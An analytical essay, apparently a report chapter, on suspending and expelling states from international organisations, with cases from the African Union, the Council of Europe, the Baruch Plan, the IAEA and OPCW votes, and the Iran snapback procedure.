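Suspension has often ended with an election but less often with the coup leader's departure. The African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013 and readmitted it a year later, after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won a presidential election. It readmitted Gabon in 2025 after that country's coup leader had also won a presidential election. The Union's rules bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that end a suspension, but it readmitted both countries anyway.

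Madagascar's first suspension, from 2009 to 2014, achieved more. Andry Rajoelina had taken power with the army's support, and southern African governments persuaded him and the president he had replaced not to stand in the 2013 election. Those governments' persistence probably mattered at least as much as the suspension. Rajoelina was elected president in 2018, but soldiers overthrew him in October 2025, and the Union suspended Madagascar again the next day.

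After coups between 2020 and 2023, both the African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. In January 2025 all three left ECOWAS but stayed in the African Union. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) again attributes the ECOWAS withdrawals to a wish to save face.

Suspension cannot fully explain why Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS, because they stayed in the African Union, which had also suspended them. ECOWAS had gone further by imposing heavy economic sanctions on Mali and Niger and threatening to invade Niger. Leaving also ended the ECOWAS court's jurisdiction over the three countries' later acts. In December 2023 the court had ordered Niger to free its deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, and Niger still had not done so when it left.

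### How often organisations suspend members, and which states escape

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore collected every departure they could find from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, covering 198 countries. They counted only formal organisations with at least three members, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, which excludes Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council. They relied mainly on news reports, along with archives and correspondence with the organisations' staff, so they may have missed some suspensions from obscure bodies.

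Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reports 488 departures, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, a category that includes the few permanent expulsions. That is little more than one suspension a year across all the organisations. Suspensions became more frequent from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined.

Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions followed what the two authors call political backsliding, such as a coup, a seriously flawed election or a large decline in human rights. Their 2014 paper put the share at 56 per cent, based on 95 suspensions since the Second World War. The change suggests that the figure depends considerably on how they classify borderline cases.

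Almost 80 per cent of suspended states eventually return, compared with about half of those that withdraw. This partly reflects the purpose of suspension, since most decisions state what the member must do to be reinstated. But a state's return does not show that it met those conditions, as Syria's return to the Arab League illustrates.

An express suspension clause is a poor predictor of whether an organisation will suspend a member. A 2014 study of 229 founding charters found such a clause in 77. Only 18 charters combined one with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for political backsliding. Other organisations had done so without a suspension clause.

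Whether a violator is suspended depends on both its power and the decision rule. In data for 1980 to 2010, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, found fewer suspensions of states with large oil resources. Larger memberships and voting rules that give members more opportunities to block a decision also reduced suspensions. In their later work, greater economic strength and alliances with regional powers protected states too. Being an American ally appeared to help in the 2014 study, but the result was not statistically significant.

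Buscemi notes that the measures against Russia in 2022 contradict the finding about oil. But one exception does not refute a statistical tendency. The study was also about democratic backsliding, while most of the measures against Russia were a response to its invasion of Ukraine. The Committee of Ministers did not suspend Russia when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Evidently, a very grave violation can overcome the protection a state has in less serious cases.

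### What suspension does to a state

To estimate the effect on a state's reputation, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a political risk rating that a private firm produces for investors. It runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less risk. They compared each country with itself in different years between 1984 and 2017, controlling for its previous rating, economic growth, income, trade and wars. They also controlled for whether it had recently suffered a coup, serious election irregularities or a decline in democracy or human rights.

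A country's rating was 2.7 points lower in years when an organisation suspended it for political backsliding, which is 18 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. One component of the rating, a 12-point score for the safety of investments, fell by 0.28 points, or 12 per cent of its standard deviation. The declines were concentrated in poorer countries, and the overall rating fell most clearly in regimes between democracy and autocracy. There was no clear effect on autocracies or richer economies.

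Even these small declines are hard to attribute to suspension. When an organisation suspends a country the day after a coup, the year's rating reflects both events. The control for backsliding is a yes-or-no variable, so a violent coup and a moderate fall in a democracy score count the same. If organisations suspend the worst offenders, as the 2014 paper found, the apparent effect of suspension will include some of the effect of their worse violations.

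The risk rating makes the problem worse because it includes points for government stability and for keeping the military out of politics. A coup lowers both directly, whether or not anyone suspends the country. The investment score is less exposed to this direct effect, but its decline is the less robust result.

A two-stage model partly corrects for selection. The first stage predicts which states will commit violations, and the second estimates the effect of suspension among them. With this correction, the fall in the overall rating remained, but the fall in the investment score was no longer statistically significant. The correction is incomplete because the first stage does not predict which violators the other members will suspend, and allies, oil and economic strength affect that choice.

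Suspended states were also more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council and from other organisations or governments. In April 2012, for example, West African and other organisations suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in May. A regional suspension may make it easier for others to act, but a grave crisis could also cause both the suspension and the later sanctions.

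Suspension had no measurable effect on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or the intensity of civil war. Human rights were worse while a suspension was in force, but the researchers think this was more likely due to the continuing crisis than to the penalty. They had no comparable data on smaller concessions, such as a transitional government or the end of emergency rule. The findings therefore suggest that suspension does not bring deep reform, though it may still win limited concessions.

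Data on suspensions also cannot measure how often the threat of suspension works, because a government that backs down is not suspended. If a government leaves first, as Greece did in 1969 and the Maldives did when the Commonwealth threatened to suspend it in 2016, the dataset counts a withdrawal.

### Whether expulsion releases the violator

The main argument against expulsion is that it frees the state that most needs restraint. A member has obligations, and other members can question it, inspect it or take it to court. Expulsion may end all of this. Having used its heaviest penalty, the organisation also has nothing further to threaten. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey cite the lawyer C. W. Jenks, who called expulsion a "clumsy weapon".

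How much a state escapes depends on whether its obligations come with membership or from a separate treaty.

| Case | Obligations after exclusion | Outside scrutiny | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Continued, according to the OAS, but Cuba disagreed | Reports without visits | The government stayed in power and did not return |
| Honduras, 2009 | Continued | A visit by the human rights commission | A new election, but Zelaya did not regain office |
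| Russia in the Council of Europe, 2022 | The human rights Convention ended after six months | The Court, for acts up to 16 September 2022 | Russia continued the war |
| African Union suspensions after coups | Continue | Envoys and monitoring | Often an election, which the coup leader sometimes won |

Russia also belonged to the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, which lets a committee inspect prisons. States outside the Council of Europe can be parties to the convention, so Russia remained formally bound by it after being expelled from the Council. But in 2025 Russia withdrew, complaining that the Council had blocked the election of a Russian to the committee. An expelled state can remain bound by an inspection treaty, but it has less reason to stay if it has no say in how the treaty is run.

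The argument also assumes that the organisation could influence the state while it was a member. The Council of Europe had tried a milder penalty on Russia in 2014, when the Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes after the annexation of Crimea. Russia boycotted the Assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its contribution to the Council, about €33 million a year. In June 2019 the Assembly restored the votes by 118 to 62, with 10 abstentions, although Russia still held Crimea.

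Supporters of Russia's return said they were protecting Russians' access to the Strasbourg Court. That access did benefit individuals, since Russia usually paid the compensation the Court awarded, though it often left the laws and practices behind the violations unchanged. But Russia's membership gave the Council little influence over the government's most serious decisions and did not prevent the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

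Two months before that vote, Dzehtsiarou and Coffey had proposed that the Council should prefer exclusion if a state's continued membership does more harm to the Council's legitimacy and effectiveness than expulsion would. They argue that the loss of protection for individuals counts against exclusion, but cannot justify membership forever if the Council cannot improve the situation there. They think the case for expulsion is stronger in a regional human rights body, which depends on shared values, than in a global body for peace and security.

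The 2022 decision was reasonable by that test. Russia was waging war on another member and had long resisted the Court's more important judgments. The harm fell mainly on people in Russia, who lost a remedy for new abuses just as repression was increasing.

Expulsion can also protect the organisation, as a comparison between the Council of Europe and the OSCE suggests. Russia remained in the OSCE and continued to obstruct its work. The Council of Europe lost Russia's contributions, but its other members covered the gap, and in 2023 it set up a register of the damage caused by the invasion. Much of this difference comes from the voting rules, because Russia had a veto over almost everything in the OSCE, while a two-thirds majority could outvote it on most matters in the Council. Expelling an obstructive member helps most when that member has a veto, but the other members are usually least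 able to expel it in that case.

Expelling a member may also threaten the organisation's survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, found that most organisations survive the departure of an average member, but that losing a founding or economically powerful one can endanger them. They studied voluntary withdrawals, but the risk is probably similar when an economically powerful member is expelled, because it would take the same money and markets with it.

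There is little evidence that exclusion deters other states. The African Union's penalty for coups is well known and almost certain to be applied, yet between 2020 and 2023 soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. There might have been more coups without the rule, but officers who expect to rule a country are apparently willing to accept some years of exclusion from the Union's meetings.

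The threat of exclusion should work better where membership brings benefits that a government wants to keep. In May 2022 Russian officials listed the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization among the bodies that Russia might leave, but Russia left neither. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that Russia had more to lose by leaving them than by leaving the Council of Europe, from which it mainly received adverse judgments. Exclusion is therefore a weak threat from a body that offers members little except scrutiny, because a violator may be glad to leave.

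A graded penalty avoids some of these problems. Honduras lost its seat while its obligations continued, and the human rights commission could still enter the country. But such a penalty works only if the state remains a member and the other members keep the penalty in place until it complies. The three Sahel states left ECOWAS, and the Council of Europe's Assembly restored Russia's voting rights although Russia had not met its demands.

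Measures short of suspension can succeed. In December 2017 the Committee of Ministers took Azerbaijan back to the Strasbourg Court for refusing to free the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov, as an earlier judgment required. An Azerbaijani court released him the following August. Turkey faced the same procedure over the philanthropist Osman Kavala, but was still holding him three years after the Court ruled against it in 2022. Both states remained members, so the Court could still hear new complaints against them.

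## The veto in nuclear and chemical weapons control

A body that controls weapons has less time to deal with a violator than one that protects human rights, because a state that breaks the rules may soon be too well armed to punish. In 1946 the United States proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishing states that broke a treaty on atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. The agencies that now oversee nuclear and chemical materials give no member a veto, but they can impose only mild penalties and must turn to the Security Council for more severe ones.

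### Warning time in the Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department prepared the American position. It relied on a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared in March.

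The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police plants owned by national governments, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium and thorium and run every nuclear activity with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). States would keep only harmless activities, such as running power stations on fuel supplied by the Authority. Since no state would be allowed an enrichment plant, inspectors would not have to work out what a national plant was for.

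A government could still seize one of the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants wrote that a seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent" (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive). Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports their estimate that the violator would then need about a year to make enough weapons to pose a serious threat. One consultant imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to take over a factory. In that scenario, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the factory from the air first. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have all of them if the system collapsed.

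The report did not discuss punishment. James Conant, a senior American science administrator, had told the consultants to leave sanctions to the Security Council, and one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on such a political subject. The omission fitted the design, because the seizure itself would warn every government, and each could then decide what to do without a vote.

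But the plan depended on the estimate of a year's warning, which relied partly on "denatured" fuel. The consultants believed a state could not use this fuel in a bomb without long treatment. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, so the real warning might have been shorter.

### The veto Baruch wanted to remove

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch thought that a warning was worth little unless punishment was certain to follow. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. They also argued that no plan could offer absolute security, but Truman sided with Baruch.

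Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
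- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running dangerous projects without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch, like the consultants, estimated that a state could build a bomb about 12 months after seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants thought a year was long enough for other states to respond, but Baruch concluded that it left no time for the Security Council to argue over a response and then fail to agree.

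He asked the permanent members to give up only the power to veto punishment of a state that had broken the atomic treaty, a narrower proposal than many summaries suggest. They would keep the veto on other matters, including other questions about atomic energy. A later American memorandum, which Wu summarises, left everyday decisions to the Authority. The Council could enforce the Authority's rulings on lesser matters as procedural questions, to which the veto had never applied.

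Without the veto, the Council would presumably have kept its ordinary threshold, which in 1946 was seven votes out of eleven. To block its punishment, an accused state on the Council would have needed four other members to vote against it or abstain. The United States could have counted on Britain and probably several others, while the Soviet Union had only one reliable ally on the Council, Poland. The clause would therefore have put only the Soviet Union in serious danger, even though it applied equally to both countries.

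The United States had insisted on the veto a year earlier, when states were drafting the UN Charter, because it would not let others send American forces into battle without its consent. Wu attributes the change in the American position partly to the bomb's destructive power and partly to growing American mistrust of the Soviet Union, which had used its veto often in the Council's first months.

Baruch proposed to restrict the veto through the treaty, without amending the Charter. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text that the United States put forward on 5 December, in which the permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. The American side argued that this left the Charter's unanimity rule intact, since states would accept the restriction freely. The argument is sound on the Charter, but a permanent member prepared to break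 the treaty by building a bomb could also break its promise not to veto, and under the Charter its vote would still have blocked the Council.

### The Soviet counterproposal

On 19 June, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic weapons first and left the details of control for later. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance, and would be subject to the veto.

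Under this plan, a government accused of building a bomb would also have been responsible for punishing whoever built it. If other states had taken the case to the Council, a permanent member could have vetoed any action against itself. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it had any way to check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

In July Gromyko said that it would be wrong, "and perhaps fatal", to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. The Soviet Union had practical as well as legal reasons for this position. The United States and its friends had a majority in almost every UN body, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the new Authority to be American in reality. The Soviet government also feared that inspectors would reveal its atomic sites to a country that could bomb them.

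The Soviet Union was more flexible about inspection. By the end of 1946, Gromyko accepted that the control bodies could make some of their own decisions by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, thinks the Americans should have explored this offer because it would have moved the discussion from the veto to the inspectors' powers, a much less sensitive subject.

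### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by 10 votes to 0. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Dutch representative had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much everyone else agreed on, but did not press the idea.

The abstentions did not defeat the report, since the Commission worked by majority. In the Security Council, however, the Soviet veto prevented the plan's adoption, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The Council sent the subject back to the Commission in March 1947. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work.

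Even without that veto, the plan would have failed, because it had to become a treaty. A majority can decide how to punish members, but it cannot make a state join. The text that Gromyko sent to Moscow said that the control system would start only when every country needed for its success had ratified it, and the Soviet Union was obviously one of those countries.

### Whether the veto clause caused the failure

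The two sides in the Commission disagreed about both the veto over punishment and whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after controls were in place. Neither would accept the other's sequence. Kihss mistakenly called the veto the only major disagreement, a natural impression after a month of argument about it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to produce the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials believed that their country would keep its monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. The planned stages also favoured the United States, which would learn about Soviet uranium deposits early and surrender its own bombs last. If it disliked what it learned, it could stop the process and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call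 this option a hidden American veto.

No voting rule could solve the underlying problem. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to strike the Soviet Union, which would have considered that a threat to its existence.

Zaidi and Dafoe also call the veto "strategically irrelevant". They cite Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who pointed out in 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, whatever happened in the Council. This argument is persuasive when the accused state is a great power, because only war or the threat of war is likely to stop it, and its enemies would not leave the decision to fight to a vote. The argument is less persuasive when a great power protects a smaller violator. Other states may then be willing to impose sanctions, but not to fight or act without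 the Council's authority. Baruch was thinking of the Soviet Union, but his argument against the veto fits later cases such as Syria and North Korea better.

The evidence on Soviet intentions is thinner than on American ones. The most direct statement comes from Gromyko, who wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was a diplomat recalling Stalin's decisions, but the timing of the Soviet programme supports him. A former scientific adviser at the talks wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union had proposed a different bargain in 1947, much like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that universal agreement along those lines could probably have slowed the arms race considerably. But such an agreement would have required Stalin to stop his programme.

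The veto clause therefore probably did not cause the failure, although it did some damage. Baruch told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The clause also let the Soviet Union reject the plan by appealing to the Charter, without having to explain its objection to inspectors.

### The IAEA's decision rules

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a weaker version of the proposed Authority. Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert declared peaceful nuclear material to weapons. The agency does not own uranium or run power stations.

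The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all parties except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept these safeguards on all their nuclear material. Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Because the treaty lets them keep their nuclear weapons, it avoids Baruch's hardest problem, which was how to punish a great power for building a bomb.

A 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions at the IAEA. It always includes the most advanced nuclear states, but each member has one vote and none has a veto. The Agency's Statute separates the consequences of a violation as follows.

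| Step | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a state has not complied with its safeguards obligations | Board of Governors | Majority of members present and voting |
| Report to the Security Council | Board of Governors; the Statute says that it "shall" report a finding | The same |
| Cutting assistance and asking for the return of equipment, if the state does not correct the problem in a reasonable time | Board of Governors | The same |
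| Suspension of membership rights under Article XIX, for persistent violations | General Conference of all members, on the Board's recommendation | Two thirds of members present and voting |
| Sanctions or force | UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |

The Statute does not provide for expulsion, and it does not stop an accused state on the Board from voting on its own case.

Abstentions do not count under any of the Agency's thresholds, so a minority of the Board can make a serious finding. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find that Syria had secretly built a nuclear reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. The finding was valid even though fewer than half of the 35 members supported it and Russia and China voted against it.

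Suspension has been much harder to achieve. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, other members tried at the General Conference of September 1982 to suspend Israel's rights, but did not get the two-thirds majority they needed. The Conference then voted 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, as the General Assembly had rejected South Africa's. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away from the Agency's work for several months.

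### North Korea's withdrawal in 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The Board asked to inspect two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended this decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

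On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya), with 4 abstentions. China could not block the Board's finding, but it could veto sanctions in the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to honour its obligations but imposed no sanctions. China abstained.

The dispute worsened in the spring of 1994, when North Korea removed the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the Board cut off the Agency's technical assistance to North Korea, except for medical projects. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the Agency.

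North Korea gave up little by withdrawing, because it had already lost most of the assistance. Withdrawal did not free it from inspection, because its duty to accept safeguards came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement under it, not from membership of the Agency. The Agency maintained that both still applied, and some inspectors stayed at Yongbyon until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. Unlike the drafters of the European human rights Convention, the drafters of the nuclear treaties had separated the obligation from membership.

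The United States was preparing a Security Council resolution on sanctions when North Korea left the Agency. China opposed the resolution, and the Council never voted on it. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that week, and in October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and new power stations. The Agency's finding had helped start the negotiations, but North Korea's bargaining power came from its plutonium.

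In January 2003 North Korea announced again that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following month, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 31 to 0 to report North Korea to the UN Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council took no action because China, which had voted for the report, preferred talks. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

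### Iran's referral in 2006

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building nuclear facilities it had not declared. The Agency's reports in 2003 described many breaches over 18 years, including secret work on enriching uranium. The Board deplored the breaches but chose not to make a formal finding of non-compliance, which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to keep the threat of a referral available.

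After Iran resumed part of its programme in August 2005, the Board made the finding on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China were among those that abstained. The Statute appears to require the Board to send its report at once, but the Board waited until 4 February 2006, when it voted 27 to 3 for a report, with 5 abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against.

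Russia and China voted for the report this time, after the other permanent members had agreed that the Council would take no action before March. The concession was important because either state could later veto sanctions. Their support was probably worth the four-month delay. A report passed against their votes would have been equally valid, but the Council might not have acted on it, just as it did not act on the Syria report in 2011.

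Iran called the report political, arguing that the Agency had found no diversion of declared material to weapons. The Agency had indeed found none, but a state also breaks its safeguards agreement by failing to declare material. Iran responded to the report by ending the more intrusive inspections it had accepted voluntarily since 2003. Reporting a state to a stronger body can therefore reduce the weaker body's access.

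The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran on 23 December 2006. The vote was unanimous, but the text was milder than the United States had wanted, and it allowed Russia to finish the power station it was building for Iran at Bushehr. In March 2007 the IAEA's Board suspended 22 of its 55 technical assistance projects in Iran to comply with the Council's resolution.

### Syria and the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every party, including the permanent members of the Security Council. The OPCW's members can restrict or suspend a violator's rights, but the Convention forbids them to expel any party. A violator therefore keeps its obligations and must still admit inspectors.

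Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb the country. The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. In it, the Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, but attacks with chlorine, and later sarin, continued.

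The Council's commitment to act had little effect, because each measure needed a new resolution that Russia could veto. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the use of chlorine. The Council had set up a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators in 2015 to identify who was responsible. But the team had to disband after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate three times in October and November 2017, as the team was blaming Syria's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

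The OPCW's members replaced the Joint Investigative Mechanism themselves. In June 2018 their Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

Suspending Syria's rights took two votes with different totals. Under Article XII of the Convention, the 41-member Executive Council first asks a state to correct a problem. If the state fails to do so in time, the Council can recommend that the Conference suspend the state's rights. The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28. In July 2020, 29 members voted to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, and to recommend action by the Conference if it did not. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and 9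 members abstained. If two of the 29 had abstained, the motion would have failed.

Syria missed the deadline, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The motion won 85 per cent of the votes cast. If abstentions had counted, as they do in the Executive Council, it would have had 64 per cent and narrowly failed. Under the actual rule, at least 29 of the 34 abstainers would have had to vote against the motion to defeat it.

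Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the Executive Council and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold any office. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights. The loss was mainly symbolic, and the Syrian government still did not give the OPCW a complete account of its weapons. The suspension was still in force when Assad fell in December 2024. His successors promised to cooperate and let inspectors visit sites that his government had concealed. The change of government led to this cooperation, not the suspension.

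Even a permanent member of the Security Council can lose influence in the OPCW. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The election did not require proof of a violation, and Russia could not veto the result.

### The return to the Security Council

A technical body can establish a violation and withdraw privileges by majority vote, and a Security Council veto cannot stop it. Only the Security Council can impose trade bans that bind all UN members or authorize the use of force. In these cases, the size of the technical body's majority had very little effect on the outcome in the Council.

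| Case | Vote in the technical body (for, against, abstaining) | Position of the permanent members | Result in the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28–2–4 | China opposed sanctions | A call to comply |
| North Korea, 2003 | 31–0–2 | China and Russia preferred talks | No sanctions until the nuclear test of 2006 |
| Iran, 2006 | 27–3–5 | All five agreed to act | Sanctions within eleven months |
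| Syria's reactor, 2011 | 17–6–11 | China and Russia voted against the finding | No action |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2021 | 87–15–34 | Russia had already vetoed both sanctions and investigators | No sanctions |

The near-unanimous report on North Korea in 2003 led to no action for more than three years, while the more divided vote on Iran led to sanctions within the year, because Russia and China had agreed to it. However, five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the violations differed in gravity.

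Even without Council action, a finding can give other governments an agreed account of the facts and a justification for their own sanctions. The European Union imposed sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists over chemical weapons while the Council was deadlocked. Such sanctions bind only the governments that impose them, so they do little harm to a state whose main suppliers are its protectors.

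States have also used force without the Council's approval, as Wallace predicted. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons, four days after Russia had vetoed another proposal for an investigation. The veto denied the attackers the Council's authority, and most international lawyers doubted that the strikes were legal.

A veto can also keep penalties in place when they continue until the Council votes to lift them. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions expired unless the Council renewed it each year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, so the panel closed while the sanctions remained in force.

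Drafters can use this deliberately, as they did for Iran. A clause in a 2015 resolution brought the earlier UN sanctions back in September 2025, although Russia and China objected.

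## Penalties that take effect unless members stop them

The UN's sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because the Security Council did not agree to stop them. The clause that restored them is a reverse decision rule, under which a veto or a blocking minority keeps the penalty in place instead of protecting the accused state.

If an assembly of twelve members needs two thirds of its membership to expel one of them, five members can save the accused state by voting no or abstaining. If expulsion instead took effect unless two thirds voted to stop it, the accused state would need eight votes, and every abstention would count against it. The reversal matters most under consensus, because a single member who could have blocked the expulsion can now ensure it by objecting to stopping it. Under a simple majority, the reversal makes a difference only when neither side has seven votes.

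### The procedure in Resolution 2231

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council agreed that, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps, it would end the sanctions imposed after Iran was referred to it in 2006.

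The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. Resolution 2231 therefore created a procedure that diplomats call "snapback":

1. Any state taking part in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
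3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.
4. The complaining state can end the process before then by informing the Council that the problem has been resolved.

The draft resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted needs the usual nine of 15 votes and no veto. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing it, and any seven members could do so by abstaining. Sievers and Daws (2020) report in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

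Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran only for a limited time, because the procedure would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had returned first. They also benefited from a second reverse rule in the same resolution. If the commission overseeing the deal recommended certain nuclear sales to Iran, the sales counted as approved unless the Council rejected the recommendation within five working days, and Russia or China could veto a rejection.

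### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use the procedure in August 2020. In a paper that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that Resolution 2231 gave "the United States" a fixed right to restore the sanctions, whether or not it still took part in the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed. The Council's president took no action, and the Council did not vote. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

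France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal. They first complained about Iran under the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended the deadline indefinitely. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors left the country. That August, the three European governments wrote in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office that Iran had no civilian justification for its stock of highly enriched uranium, which the inspectors could no longer account for.

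On 28 August the three governments, known as the E3 (2025), notified the Council, each "acting individually". This wording presumably meant that the complaint would stand even if one of them had no right to make it.

In the Council's vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing sanctions relief for Iran, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if the three Western permanent members had abstained.

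Nine votes would have been just enough to impose new sanctions under the ordinary rule, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. Some of the nine members might also have hesitated to vote for new sanctions. Slovenia's representative, for example, explained his vote as a message that "a reset is urgently needed".

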